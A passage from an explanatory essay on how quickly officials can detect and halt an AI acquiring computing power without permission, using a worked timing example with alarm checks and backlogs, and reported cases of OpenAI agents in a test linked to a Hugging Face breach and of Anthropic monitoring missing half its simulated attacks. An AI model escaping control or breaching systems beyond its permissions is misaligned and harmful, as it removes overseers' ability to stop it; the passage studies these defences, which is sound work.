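Both times in the inequality are measured from when the AI begins acquiring what it needs. Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which a capable system is out of control but still depends on computers that the authorities can identify. Nobody knows how long that period would last, so officials can work only on shortening their own four steps.

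An example with invented numbers shows how the steps add up. Suppose an AI begins to acquire computing power without permission and will be hard to stop after 60 days. Inspectors compare records once a month, so they may not notice for 30 days. Only one in 20 of their alarms is real, so they carry out a further check. It takes a week, confirms 90% of real cases and wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms. If the check is positive, the chance that the alarm is real rises from 5% to about 49%. A second, independent check takes another week and raises it to about 94%. Officials then need a week to decide, and engineers need five days to act:

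30 + 14 + 7 + 5 = 56 days

After two checks, the engineers finish on day 56, four days before the deadline. A third check would make the officials more than 99% sure, but the engineers would finish on day 63, three days too late. If the officials acted after one check, the engineers would finish on day 49, but there would be a roughly even chance that they had shut down something harmless.

How certain officials need to be depends on what they plan to do. A 50% chance that the alarm is real is enough to justify pausing one customer's account, but not cutting off a city's electricity. Officials therefore delay longest over an ambiguous alarm when their only available response is drastic.

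Frequent false alarms also cause delay because investigators have to get through all of them. Suppose the inspectors in the example can investigate 10 alarms a week but 15 arrive. The backlog grows by five a week, so after 12 weeks 60 alarms are waiting, and a new one will wait six weeks. The engineers would then finish on day 98. Raising the threshold for an alarm would shorten the queue, but the inspectors would miss more real cases. Even a single discrepancy can take a long time to resolve; the dispute at Tokai lasted two years.

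OpenAI had a timely alarm before the Hugging Face breach but wrongly let the test continue. On 27 June 2026, two weeks before the breach reached its height, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity by the agents. The staff on call investigated and decided that the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI later wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

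OpenAI has since begun requiring responders to pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, Axios reports. This gives them half an hour in total to confirm the alarm and decide what to do. The rule is practical for OpenAI because pausing a test does little harm, but it helps only if the alarm goes off. Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks ten times each against its own monitoring, which failed to detect half of the attacks in any of their ten runs.

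Suppliers can apply a similar rule to goods. If a DNA company holds a flagged order while it investigates, a slow investigation delays an honest customer but gives an AI nothing. A chip maker could do the same with a doubtful shipment. This is an advantage of watching chokepoints, because confirming the alarm and deciding what to do no longer use up the time available. The advantage ends at delivery, so it does not help with chips that smugglers already have.
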